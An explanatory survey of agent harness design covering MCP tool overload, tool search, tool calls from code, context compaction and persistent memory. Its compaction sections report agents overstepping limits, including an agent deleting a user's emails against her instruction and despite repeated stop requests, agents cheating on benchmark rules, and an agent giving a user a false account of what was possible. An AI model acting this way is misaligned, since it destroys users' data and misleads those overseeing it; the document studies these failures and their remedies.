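The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Before Anthropic released it in November 2024, developers usually wrote a separate adapter for each pairing of an agent with a service. Connecting 10 agents to 50 services could take 500 adapters. With MCP, each agent and each service needs only one adapter, for a total of 60.

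A service offers its tools through a program called an MCP server. The harness gets the list of tools from each connected server, puts their definitions in the context, and passes the model's calls to the right server. About 10,000 servers appeared within 13 months.

MCP made tool overload common because connecting a service usually brings in all its tools at once. Server developers write their definitions without knowing what else a user has connected, so an agent can end up with three ways to send a message. According to Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, most harnesses that use MCP load every definition at the start. Li, Song and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash's one-million-token window holds the definitions of at most 774 Alibaba Cloud tools, and Claude Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window holds 125. Both are fewer than the 921 tools in one of Alibaba Cloud's security products.

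### Do models choose worse from longer lists?

Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, tested how well models choose tools as a catalogue grows, using the real catalogue of an office assistant made by their employer, Superhuman. They enlarged the catalogue from 51 to 584 tools and gave models requests that describe a need without naming a tool, such as "email the team about Monday's deadline". They scored the choices by F1, which falls when a model misses suitable tools or picks unsuitable ones. When a request did name the tool, models scored above 90% at every size.

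Other tests found much smaller losses. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models either only the definitions a task needed or 128 definitions that included them. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) compared a hand-picked set of tools with the full set on 32 scenarios.

| Test | Tools shown | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and Perry, GPT-5.4 | 51, then 584 | F1 from 58.2 to 42.1 |
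| Gillespie and Perry, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51, then 584 | F1 from 66.3 to 45.9 |
| Patel and colleagues, 14 models | needed tools, then 128 | accuracy down 2.3 points |
| *ToolBottleneckBench* | needed tools, then all | success down 2.9 points, not significant |

Overlap between tools probably explains much of the difference. Patel's team took the extra definitions from unrelated fields, whereas Superhuman's catalogue has several email clients, project trackers and writing aids. This fits Liu's finding that competing statements do far more harm than neutral text. Patel's test also had only 31 tasks per condition.

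Part of the drop at Superhuman comes from the scoring. As the catalogue grew, the average number of suitable tools per request rose from 1.6 to 3.2, so a model that picked only one suitable email tool lost points for missing the others. But the share of GPT-5.4's picks that were suitable, which doesn't depend on how many tools it missed, also fell, from 68% to 60%.

Newer models seem to handle irrelevant tools better. In *ComplexMCP*, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 held up as more of these tools were added, while the older GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did clearly worse with more than 300.

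### Fewer tools, with less overlap

The simplest remedy is to connect fewer services and merge tools that do the same job. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel. Tool search cannot fully prevent these failures. When Gillespie and Perry showed GPT-5.4 only 20 tools, always including the suitable ones, its score still fell from 79.0 to 68.8 as the catalogue grew, partly because of the scoring problem and partly because the model confused similar tools.

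Merging tools can limit the questions they help answer. A single tool that lists everyone over their travel budget could replace separate tools for staff, expenses and limits, but it can't be used to answer a question about hotel prices. Someone also has to do the merging, and users rarely control the tool definitions on other companies' servers.

Longer definitions sometimes help a model use a tool correctly. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, adding sample calls to definitions raised accuracy on complicated tool arguments from 72% to 90%, although the company no longer recommends sample calls for its newest models.

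### Searching for tools on demand

With tool search, the context starts with a search tool and a few definitions that the agent uses all the time. Anthropic's version works as follows:

1. The developer marks the other tools as deferred, which keeps their definitions out of the context.
2. When the model needs, say, to open a request on GitHub, it searches for "github".
3. The search program compares the query with the names and descriptions of the deferred tools and adds the matching definitions to the context, usually three to five of them.
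4. The model calls one of these tools in the normal way.

In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this cut the context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. On internal tests with large tool sets, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. Anthropic does not describe the tasks in these tests.

Harnesses differ in when they start deferring tool definitions. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Claude Code loads only a core subset of its 43 tools, and Codex defers MCP tools by default. Hermes waits until the definitions would fill 10% of the context window. In a window of one million tokens, that threshold is 100,000 tokens, ten times the level at which Anthropic recommends tool search.

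Independent tests also found gains, but smaller ones. GPT-5.4 scored 42.1 when Gillespie and Perry gave it all 584 tools, and 52.5 when they used embeddings to pick 20 for each request. With OpenAI's built-in tool search, it scored 50.3. Selecting tools by keyword with BM25 lowered the score to 32.8, worse than giving it every tool, because office tools share so much vocabulary. Codex's tool search also uses BM25, but it may do better because the model writes the query and can try again.

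The main risk of having a model search for tools is that it will miss one the task needs. *ComplexMCP* has 47 tasks in simulated apps where one action often depends on others. To send a message, an agent may first have to look up the recipient's ID and lift a block on the contact. A search for "send message" may return only the tool for the last step, and the model can't search for a step it doesn't know about.

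| *ComplexMCP* success rate | All 315 tools loaded | Search on demand | 30 tools picked in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 36.9% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.8% | 25.5% | 11.3% |

The researchers used a small embedding model, so a better search program might close some of the gap. Li, Song and colleagues describe another remedy, a system for Alibaba Cloud that records which tools depend on each other and returns the whole chain when one matches. They report that the 15 tools it recommends include 98% of the right ones, and that it cuts token use by a factor of 23.8.

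Tool search can also load some of the irrelevant tools it is meant to keep out of the context. In *Δτ-Bench* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.5 retrieved 90.4% of the relevant tools, but four out of five tools it retrieved were irrelevant. Each search adds a step, so Anthropic sees little benefit for agents that have fewer than ten tools or use all their tools in every session.

### Hiding tools without changing the cached opening

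Tool definitions normally sit near the top of the context, so removing one halfway through a task breaks the cache. In the 50-call example, removing a 950-token definition at call 30 would cost about 68 cents, while keeping it for the last 20 calls would cost less than half a cent.

Deferred tools avoid this problem because their definitions are never in the opening of the context. Anthropic's system adds them after the search that finds them, so the stored part stays valid. Hermes replaces a long list of tools with three fixed ones that search for a tool, describe it and call it. The catalogue behind them can change without changing those three definitions.

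Withdrawing a tool that the model has already seen is harder. One method is to keep the definition and have the harness reject calls to the tool. Another is to set the probability of the tool's name tokens to zero when the model writes a call. Both preserve the cache, but the definition still takes up space, and with the first method the model may waste a step on a rejected call. Bui's OpenDev instead limits its planning mode to read-only tools by leaving the others off the list, so its prompts begin differently in planning and normal work.

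### Calling tools from code

The remedies so far reduce the space that definitions take up, but tool results can take up even more. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive into a customer record. The model reads the transcript as one tool's output and then writes it out again as another tool's argument, which can add 50,000 tokens.

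Instead, the model can write a short program that calls the tools:

1. The harness turns each tool into a function that a program can call.
2. The model writes a script that uses these functions.
3. The script runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the program can reach. The tools' results go to the script and stay out of the context.
4. The model receives only what the script prints.

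Suppose a spreadsheet has 10,000 orders at 20 tokens each, and a user asks for the total value of the pending ones. With an ordinary call, all 10,000 rows enter the context, and the model has to find the pending orders and add them up. With code, it writes:

```
rows = get_rows("orders")
pending = [r for r in rows if r["status"] == "pending"]
print(sum(r["total"] for r in pending))
```

| | Ordinary call | Code |
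|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model writes to call the tool | 30 | 50 |
| Tokens of output added to the context | 200,000 | 10 |
| Cost of storing both on Claude Fable 5.2 | $2.00 | less than $0.001 |
| Cost of rereading them on each later call | $0.04 | almost nothing |

Average savings are smaller than in this example. Anthropic reports that calling tools from code cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on its internal retrieval test rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. The company's better-known drop from 150,000 to 2,000 tokens comes from a single example, in which the agent also read tool definitions from files as needed.

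Rai published the analysis plan, then compared the two methods on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. In the code condition, the model also searched for tools on demand, so the savings combine the effects of both remedies.

| Model | Success, ordinary calls | Success, code | Success, code without return formats | Tokens per task, ordinary calls and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26,602 and 4,362 |
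| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 16,779 and 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 74,608 and 7,553 |

Gemma's gain in success was not statistically significant. The fourth column shows the results when Rai removed the notes describing what each tool returns. A script has to use the correct field name, such as "total" or "amount" for the order total, and without the notes two of the three models did worse than with ordinary calls. Tool definitions often describe only the input, so a developer who switches to code may have to document the output first.

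With 2,000 tools, ordinary tool calling overflowed Qwen's context window, while calling tools through code with search solved nine of ten tasks using about 12,000 tokens per task. Rai expected results to improve further if a small model chose the tools in advance, but the experiment did not confirm this.

Patel and colleagues at PwC found that calling tools from code matched or beat ordinary calls for 11 of 14 models on a standard benchmark of tool use. The other three, all older OpenAI models, scored 20 to 27 points lower with code because they wrote line breaks incorrectly in longer scripts. The benchmark's tools only return their own arguments, so it can't measure what code saves when results are large. On tasks with a chain of calls, code used 1.5 times as many input tokens, because the instructions for writing scripts take up space. Code had a clearer advantage when a task needed many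 calls at once. With ordinary calls, Claude Sonnet 5 began leaving some out when a task needed about 72 and never completed a set of 100, but it made all 100 from a script.

An agent can also run existing command-line programs instead of calling MCP tools. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared the two on one software task. MCP used 16 times as many tokens as the command line in Codex but 43% fewer in Claude Code. Each harness had only a few runs, too few to show which approach generally uses fewer tokens.

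Running model-written code requires a secure sandbox, limits on time and memory, and monitoring, none of which ordinary tool calls need. Code can also hide problems in the data. If some rows in the spreadsheet say "Pending" with a capital letter, the script above leaves them out and prints a total that looks normal, whereas a model reading the rows might notice. And if the user wants a summary of the meeting, the model still has to read the transcript, which stays in the context until the harness deletes or shortens it.

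## Compaction: shortening the history of a long task

Compaction replaces the history of a task with a shorter version, usually a summary that the model writes, so that the work can go on when the context window is nearly full. A harness can also shorten or store a history in other ways, and each loses different information:

- Truncation deletes whole messages by position, for example everything except the last 20.
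- Tool-result clearing deletes old tool outputs by rule and leaves a short placeholder, while keeping the record that the model called the tool.
- Saving the full history to disk shortens nothing by itself, but gives the agent a file to search after the harness has removed text from the context.

Suppose an agent ran a test in step 3 of a long debugging session and got an error. After truncation, the context contains nothing about the test. After clearing, the model can see that it ran the test but not the result. A summary might include the line "the login test fails on expired sessions", but the model could also leave it out. If the history is saved on disk, the agent can look up the exact error, though it might not do so.

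### One summary cycle

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, traced how OpenAI's Codex compacts a session:

1. Codex sets a token threshold for each model, below the size of the window, so that there is still room to ask for a summary.
2. When the conversation crosses the threshold, the harness sends all of it to the model with a fixed prompt that asks for a summary.
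3. The harness replaces the conversation with the summary and carries on with the loop.
4. It warns the user that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.
5. At the next crossing, the model summarises the old summary together with everything that has happened since.

In one example, a user asks Codex to fix an error in a Python file. The agent reads the file, finds the bug on line 42, patches it and runs the tests. The long test output pushes the context over the compaction threshold. The summary must include the user's request, the fix and the test failures. If it omits the failures, the agent may assume the bug is fixed.

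Most harnesses start this process when the window is 90 to 95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They print the summary prompt they used in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The summary should cover the work done, the work in progress, the files involved, the next steps, the technical decisions with their reasons, and any user requests or constraints "that should persist". OpenCode puts the summary in a fresh context after the system prompt, so the system prompt survives every compaction. Claude Code first tries steps that take less compute, such as shortening large tool outputs, and Cursor trains its own model to write the summaries.

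### Why agents carry the summary forward

Most harnesses keep the full transcript in storage, so an agent could write a fresh summary from the complete record for each question the user asks. Tirmazi and colleagues priced this for a session with 800,000 tokens of history and a 100,000-token summary. At Claude Fable 5's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, reading the history costs $8 and writing the summary costs $5, or $13 per question. At 65 tokens per second, the writing alone takes about 26 minutes.

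Rebuilding doesn't have to be as bad as the example suggests, because prompt caching cuts the cost of reading and a 2,000-token summary would take about half a minute to write. But each new summary near the top of the context would break the cache, and once the record outgrows the window, no single call can process all of it.

Agents therefore build each summary on the one before. A fact that one summary omits will be missing from later ones unless the agent looks it up or the user repeats it.

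### Compaction as a message sent before the question

Tirmazi and colleagues describe compaction as a game against an adversary, who stands for whatever the agent will need to know later. In the version they call the Context Selection Game:

1. The adversary fixes a set of items X, such as error messages, decisions and instructions. Each item x has a size s(x).
2. The selector sees the items and keeps a subset S whose total size is at most a budget B.
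3. A query q arrives, and the selector earns a score between 0 and 1 for how well S alone answers it. The error is 1 minus the score.

Truncation and tool-result clearing fit this game because they only choose what to keep. A summary contains new text, so it belongs to the Context Generation Game. In that game, a condenser function can turn X into any message of at most B bits, and an interpreter function answers q from the message. In an agent, the condenser is the call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is a later call that reads it.

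The harness has to compact the history when the context fills up, before the user's next request or the next error message exists. If the model knew the next question, it could reduce the history to the answer. Since it doesn't, a single summary has to serve every question that might come.

This problem is known in computer science as one-way communication. Alice holds some data, Bob holds a question about it, and Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing the question. The one-way communication complexity is the length in bits of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error at or below ε. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest budget for compaction by generation equals this number. In their proof, a compaction method is a pair of functions, the condenser and the interpreter. Alice can run the condenser and Bob the interpreter, giving the same answers with a message of the same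 length, so every compaction method is a communication protocol. In the same way, Alice's and Bob's parts of any protocol can serve as a condenser and an interpreter. If the functions make random choices, the argument holds for each outcome of those choices and therefore for the average.

The result lets developers use lower bounds that mathematicians have already proved, which no improvement in models can beat. Suppose an agent has recorded the N outside packages that a project uses, and the user may later ask whether any of them is on some list of packages with security flaws. The list could name any package, so an error-free summary must contain enough information to recover the whole set. That takes at least N·log₂(U/N) bits if U packages exist. With 200 packages and names of 40 bits each, the minimum is about 6,500 bits, compared with 8,000 for writing out the names, so a summary can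 save less than a fifth of the space.

Rewriting a history can still take less space than selecting parts of it to keep. If an agent must remember exactly which of 1,024 known items it has seen, a rewritten message with one bit per item takes 1,024 bits. Keeping the seen items at 10 bits each can take up to 10,240 bits. For n items, the difference can reach a factor of log₂ n.

The theorem measures information without accounting for computation, so a short message may exist that no language model could write or read. It also covers only one compaction, while a long session has many, and it assumes nobody chooses the question after seeing the summary.

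### A commercial service and 15,000 web addresses

Tirmazi and colleagues used the theory to measure how far a real service falls short of the optimum. They chose the question "is this item in the set?", for which the best possible message size is known. A Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0, comes close to that size. To add an item, a program computes several positions from the item's text and sets those bits to 1. To check an item, it computes the positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the item is certainly absent, and if all are 1, it is probably present. A filter for N items that wrongly reports a share ε of absent items as present needs about 1.44·N·log₂(1/ε) bits. For 15,000 items and a 1% error rate, that is 143,500 bits, or 18 kilobytes.

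In one experiment, researchers put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and ran Anthropic's compaction service. The prompt told the model that it would later be asked only whether particular addresses were on the list, and that it could represent the list however it liked. They then asked 200 questions in each of three runs, half of them about addresses on the list.

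| What the model or program had | Size | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The full list | 910 kB | 2% |
| A Bloom filter with a 1% false-alarm rate | 18 kB | 0.5% (calculated) |
| A Bloom filter the size of the summary | 1.8 kB | about a third (calculated) |
| Anthropic's summary | 1.8 kB | 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% |

Random guessing would give 50%. The summaries described the kinds of addresses on the list, such as fake PayPal pages and pages about Montreal hockey, and contained an admission that many answers would be wrong. The control run with the full list shows that the model could do the task and that compaction destroyed the information.

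Few users will ask an agent this kind of question, and a language model can't easily compute a Bloom filter without running code. But agents do collect long exact lists, such as files already checked or customers already contacted, and a prose summary will not preserve them. An agent that writes the list to a file and searches it with grep gets every answer right.

### Clearing old results instead of summarising

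Tool outputs are a good target because they take up so much of the context. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, found that they made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. The researchers work at the Technical University of Munich and at JetBrains, which sells programming tools. They compared three ways of running the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

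- no management, with the history growing freely;
- clearing, which replaces every tool output older than ten turns with a placeholder;
- summarising, in which a model condenses 21 turns at a time and the last ten stay in full.

The models date from 2025. Each cell gives the share of issues solved and the average cost of an attempt.

| Model | No management | Clearing | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
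| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Both methods usually halved the cost, and clearing did about as well as summarising while needing no extra model call. Gemini with reasoning was the only model whose success rate changed significantly, falling 4 points with clearing and 9 with summarising. Summaries also made some agents work longer. Gemini without reasoning took 52 turns on average with summaries and 44 with clearing, perhaps because a summary obscures the repeated failures that would otherwise lead an agent to stop.

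The ten-turn cut-off did not carry over to OpenHands, a harness that keeps failed attempts in the history. Clearing after ten turns made results much worse there, and the researchers had to raise the limit to 58. On a sample of 50 issues, the best approach was to clear old results continually and summarise only after 43 turns had built up. This cost 7% less than clearing alone and 11% less than summarising alone.

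Price changes have since weakened the case for clearing a little at every step. Cached input was at most ten times cheaper than fresh input on the services Lindenbauer and colleagues describe, but it is 40 times cheaper on Claude Fable 5.2. Clearing an old result breaks the cache for everything after it, so the provider has to store those tokens again. In the earlier 50-call example, with 2,000 tokens per step and the last ten steps kept in full, that is about 20,000 tokens on every call. At Fable 5.2's prices this costs $0.20 per call, or about $8 over the last 40 calls, while the input for the whole task costs $1.65 if the harness clears nothing. Clearing in large batches avoids most of this expense, and the version that Salle and colleagues tested waits until it can free at least 20,000 tokens.

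### Five methods on tasks that last for hours

SWE-bench issues are short by current standards. Salle and colleagues, at the ELLIS Institute and other institutes in Tübingen, gave agents up to ten hours per task. They ran everything in OpenCode, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared five methods:

- plain self-summary, in which the working model writes the summary;
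- tool-result clearing, followed by a self-summary when the context still fills up;
- a self-summary plus a copy of the full history on disk, with its location in the summary;
- a self-summary written after the harness has deleted older blocks of the model's reasoning;
- a summary by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

The tasks came from three benchmarks. In PaperBench an agent reproduces a machine-learning paper from scratch, in ProgramBench it rebuilds a program that it can run but not read, and in PostTrainBench it trains a small language model.

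No method beat the plain self-summary by more than the margin of error on any benchmark. Some did worse on PaperBench, where scores run from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same with every method, but the two OpenAI models did not:

| Method, PaperBench | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-summary | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Tool results cleared | about the same | about the same |
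| Full history on disk | about the same | 0.24 |
| Reasoning deleted first | 0.43 | about the same |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

A developer who tested cheap summaries only on Opus 4.6 would have seen no problem. The result for the disk copy is also surprising, since the copy only adds information.

They also varied the threshold at which compaction starts, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The threshold made no measurable difference for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, although GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench with a threshold of 160,000 and about 0.60 with a threshold of 260,000. The highest threshold was only 38% of the million-token models' windows, so the experiment didn't test those models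 at the usual setting of 90 to 95%, where context rot might matter more.

Salle and colleagues explain the small effects by calling these benchmarks "compaction-friendly", since the goal never changes, no user interrupts, and the agent can reread its progress from files. The evidence is thin in places. They used three papers, two programs and six training tasks, with two runs per setting, and scored only the runs that produced a valid submission. The PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion, and Gemini rarely filled enough of its context to trigger compaction.

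### A harsher test

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, found much larger losses. They work at Fudan and Tsinghua universities and at Tencent, whose model came sixth of the twelve they tested. They collected 200 tasks in web research, coding and office work that an agent had solved in all three of its runs. They stopped one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had one of the twelve models compress the history to a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary and was allowed no more actions than the original run had needed to finish.

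On average, the agent now finished 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, it finished 68.5%. The moment of compaction mattered in opposite ways for research and for coding:

| History compacted after | Research tasks finished | Coding tasks finished | Coding, with no summary at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the run | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
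| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A coding agent's work is saved in the project's files, so late in a task it has much to build on and little left to do. The last column shows how far an agent gets from the files alone. A quarter of the way through the task, adding the summary did not improve on that result. A research agent's findings exist only in its context, so a later compaction can lose more of them.

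Chen and colleagues also sorted the errors in failed runs. When a summary omitted something important, agents more often repeated finished work and ran out of actions. When it distorted the state of the task, for example by presenting a guess as settled, they more often stopped early with an answer they had not checked.

The conditions were harsher than in a normal session. The coding histories had only about 2,300 to 5,500 tokens at the point of compaction, so compacting them to a tenth left a few hundred tokens, and no harness would compact so short a history. The agents also had no spare actions to make up for repeated work, whereas the agents in the Tübingen experiments had hours. The two sets of results are compatible. Compaction loses a lot of information, but agents with time and files can often make up for it.

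### Losing the plan

After compaction, an agent can finish its task but abandon the approach it had chosen. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied one such case in depth. A user wanted to copy text from the terminal with the mouse without getting stray line breaks. The agent, running Qwen3.8-27B in a harness called Pi, investigated for a long time and worked out that an extension could replace Pi's own copy function. The harness compacted the session before the agent had written any code. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that nothing could intercept the mouse copy.

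Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from the moment before that compaction and changed only the method. They counted how often the agent went on to build what it had planned.

| Method | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| User messages and the agent's visible text word for word, tool calls cut to one line | 24 of 35 |
| The same, but with no way to recover the agent's earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 |
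| Model-written summary (Pi's default) | 13 of 35 |
| A rule-based digest called pi-vcc | 12 of 35 |

Of the 35 default summaries, 26 stated flatly that an extension could not change the copy, although the agent had found the opposite. Some agents then treated this claim as their own confirmed finding. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a commercial model, the plan survived in 14 of 20 runs using the word-for-word method and in none of 20 using the default summary.

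The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which none of the methods leaves in the context. The word-for-word method still helped, apparently because it kept sentences that pointed the agent back to the right part of the code, such as the agent's remark that it would check how extensions connect to the terminal interface.

The word-for-word method is Woolford and Suzuki's own, and their evidence comes from a single session, which they noticed because compaction had gone wrong in it. They registered their predictions in advance, however, and they didn't tell the models scoring the results which method had produced each one. The method also saves less space than a summary, since everything the agent writes stays in the context.

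### Losing the rules

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to her post, which Willison quotes, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages and continued after she told it several times to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that she had to run to the computer to stop it.

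Yue blamed compaction. The method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger a summary, which left out the instruction. Her explanation is plausible but unproven. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she adds that she had earlier deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive but may have missed some, and that she hadn't worked this part out.

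Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent was instructed to suggest email deletions and wait for approval. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction at 100,000 tokens, a scripted message told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the other 25.

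The researchers then measured how often summaries keep such rules in general. They inserted instructions into long histories of chats, tool use and web research, and found that the methods they tested kept 17% of them on average. Good commercial agents probably keep more. Most of the summaries came from open models, two of the methods used no summary and kept almost nothing, and the researchers built many of the histories by joining separate conversations on similar topics rather than using one continuous session. GPT-5.4 mini, the one commercial model, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the material. But no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues.

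Salle and colleagues studied 44 real Claude Code sessions containing 269 user instructions and found that summaries kept 81% of the instructions. The summaries dropped only 6% of feature requests, but 36% of instructions on how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of limits on what the agent may touch. When a second model judged the summaries, the total loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, with the same contrast between types. The code often contains traces of a forgotten feature, but none of a forgotten rule such as "don't touch the database".

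The ProgramBench tasks state three rules against cheating: do not copy the original program, do not access the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary in a run was missing an average of 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing 0.51 rules on average and never all three, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Part of the rise over a run probably comes from this difference between models, because the OpenAI models compact much more often and so write most of the late summaries.

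It is unclear whether the agents cheated because compaction had removed the rules. Salle and colleagues write in their main text that cheating began before the first compaction, which would rule out that cause, but their appendix shows that this holds for only one of the models. On two of the programs, Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs and had started before any compaction in 10 of them. The two OpenAI models broke a rule in 21 runs and had started before any compaction in only 1. In 15 of the 21, the latest summary no longer contained the broken rule. But those models lose the rules in almost every summary, so the timing is weak evidence that the loss caused the cheating.

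A more careful comparison left out runs with early cheating. Agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the summaries that dropped it and 0.3% of those that kept it, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). In the Claude Code sessions the figures were 29% and 19%, also not a significant difference. Wang's email agent behaved differently, probably because its task led straight to the forbidden action. Losing a rule does harm when the agent's next step would break it, and few steps in rebuilding a program require the internet.

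### Keeping the rules

Asking for a better summary helps only a little. Salle and colleagues asked models to include constraints in their summaries, but the models dropped them anyway. Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt aimed specifically at users' rules, and the summaries of the chat histories still kept fewer than 40% of them. Users can improve the odds slightly by marking a rule as an important constraint, which raised the share that survived from 24% to 38% with one of the better summarisers.

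Storing the rules outside the summary works much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it came in and copy any lasting instruction to a separate list. The harness adds the list to the context after every summary.

| Histories | Rules in the summary alone | Rules in the separate list | Agent obeys, summary alone | Agent obeys, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
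| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Web research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

They measured obedience with two-option questions, so 54% is close to guessing. Nobody else has tested their list yet. In real use, it would need a way to remove instructions that the user has withdrawn, or it would fill up with the kind of contradictions that did the most damage in Liu's experiments.

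A simpler remedy is to keep every user message word for word. This takes little room in an agent's history, because users write so little of it. The tool-use histories in Wang's tests contained about nine user messages per 100,000 tokens, compared with 257 in the chats. The experiments on clearing and in *CompAct-Bench* kept the original task instructions intact, so rules in those instructions could not disappear. Woolford and Suzuki's method keeps all user messages, but they tested whether an agent sticks to its plan, not whether it obeys rules. No experiment here isolates the effect of keeping the user's words. A rule that should hold for a whole project can go in the project instruction file, since a harness can load the file again after each compaction.

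A copy of the history on disk is a weaker safeguard. It did not raise scores in the Tübingen experiments, and it helps only if the agent searches it. Woolford and Suzuki gave some agents a note after compaction explaining what the harness had removed and how to get it back. Those agents made 37 searches, eight of them about earlier decisions or the design. Agents with the same search tool but no explanation also made 37 searches, none about either subject. An agent that has lost a rule altogether has even less reason to look for it.

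Repeating the rule after compaction also helps. When the user's next message restated the instruction not to act, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. For an irreversible action, the harness can enforce the rule itself by refusing to run the delete command until the user approves it, whatever the summary contains.

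## Memory that lasts beyond one session

Compaction helps an agent finish its current task. Memory is information that a program stores outside the context and can load in later sessions, such as a customer's address or the way a team releases its software. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) divides a memory system into four parts: a format for the stored information, a way to extract it from conversations and tool logs, a way to retrieve it, and rules for updating and removing it. An ordinary RAG system only retrieves text from documents that someone else maintains.

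A stored fact affects an answer only after the harness puts it into the context. A summary of the current task is already in the context, but it normally disappears with the session. The two can work together. According to AAIF's *Agent memory*, OpenClaw can prompt the agent to save important facts to memory files before it summarises. What a model learned in training is the same for all users, and users can't edit the weights to correct a fact about themselves.

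### The life of one remembered fact

Suppose a user is chatting with a shopping assistant about birthday presents on 3 March and says, "Send parcels to my office from now on."

1. Storing. The program can wait for an explicit request to remember, have a model pick out lasting facts, or keep the whole transcript. Mem0, a company that sells a memory system, wants five turns of small talk to produce no memories and one turn with an important fact to produce exactly one. If the model misjudges the sentence and the program keeps no transcript, the fact is gone.
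2. Form. A plain note might read "Parcels go to the office (3 March)". A database entry has separate fields for the user, the property "parcel address", the value "office" and the date. In a graph, the user and the office are two points joined by a dated link, "receives parcels at".
3. Finding. In June the user orders a lamp. A short notes file may already be in the context. Otherwise the program has to look for the fact, and a search for "lamp" won't find it. The model has to realise that an order needs an address and search for that.
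4. Correcting. In July the user starts working from home. The program can overwrite the office, add the home address beside it, or keep both and mark the office as valid until July. Zep, a competitor of Mem0, uses validity dates.
5. Deleting. If the user asks the assistant to forget the address, the program has to remove the entry, the original message and any summary that mentions it.

### Four designs

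MemGPT, from 2023, applied an idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small working memory and its large disk. Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), written by the team that built MemGPT, describes two levels of memory. Core memory stays in the context, while old messages, documents and other facts sit in storage. The model calls functions to search storage and bring back what it needs, and the harness moves old messages out when the window fills. Storage can grow without limit, but each lookup takes a model call, and the model has to start a search when the context lacks something it needs.

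Many agents now keep their memory in ordinary files. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) describes this memory as a plain text file that the agent reads and edits to add, update or delete information. Users can open the file and correct it themselves. As with playbooks, the model can lose most of the notes in one bad rewrite.

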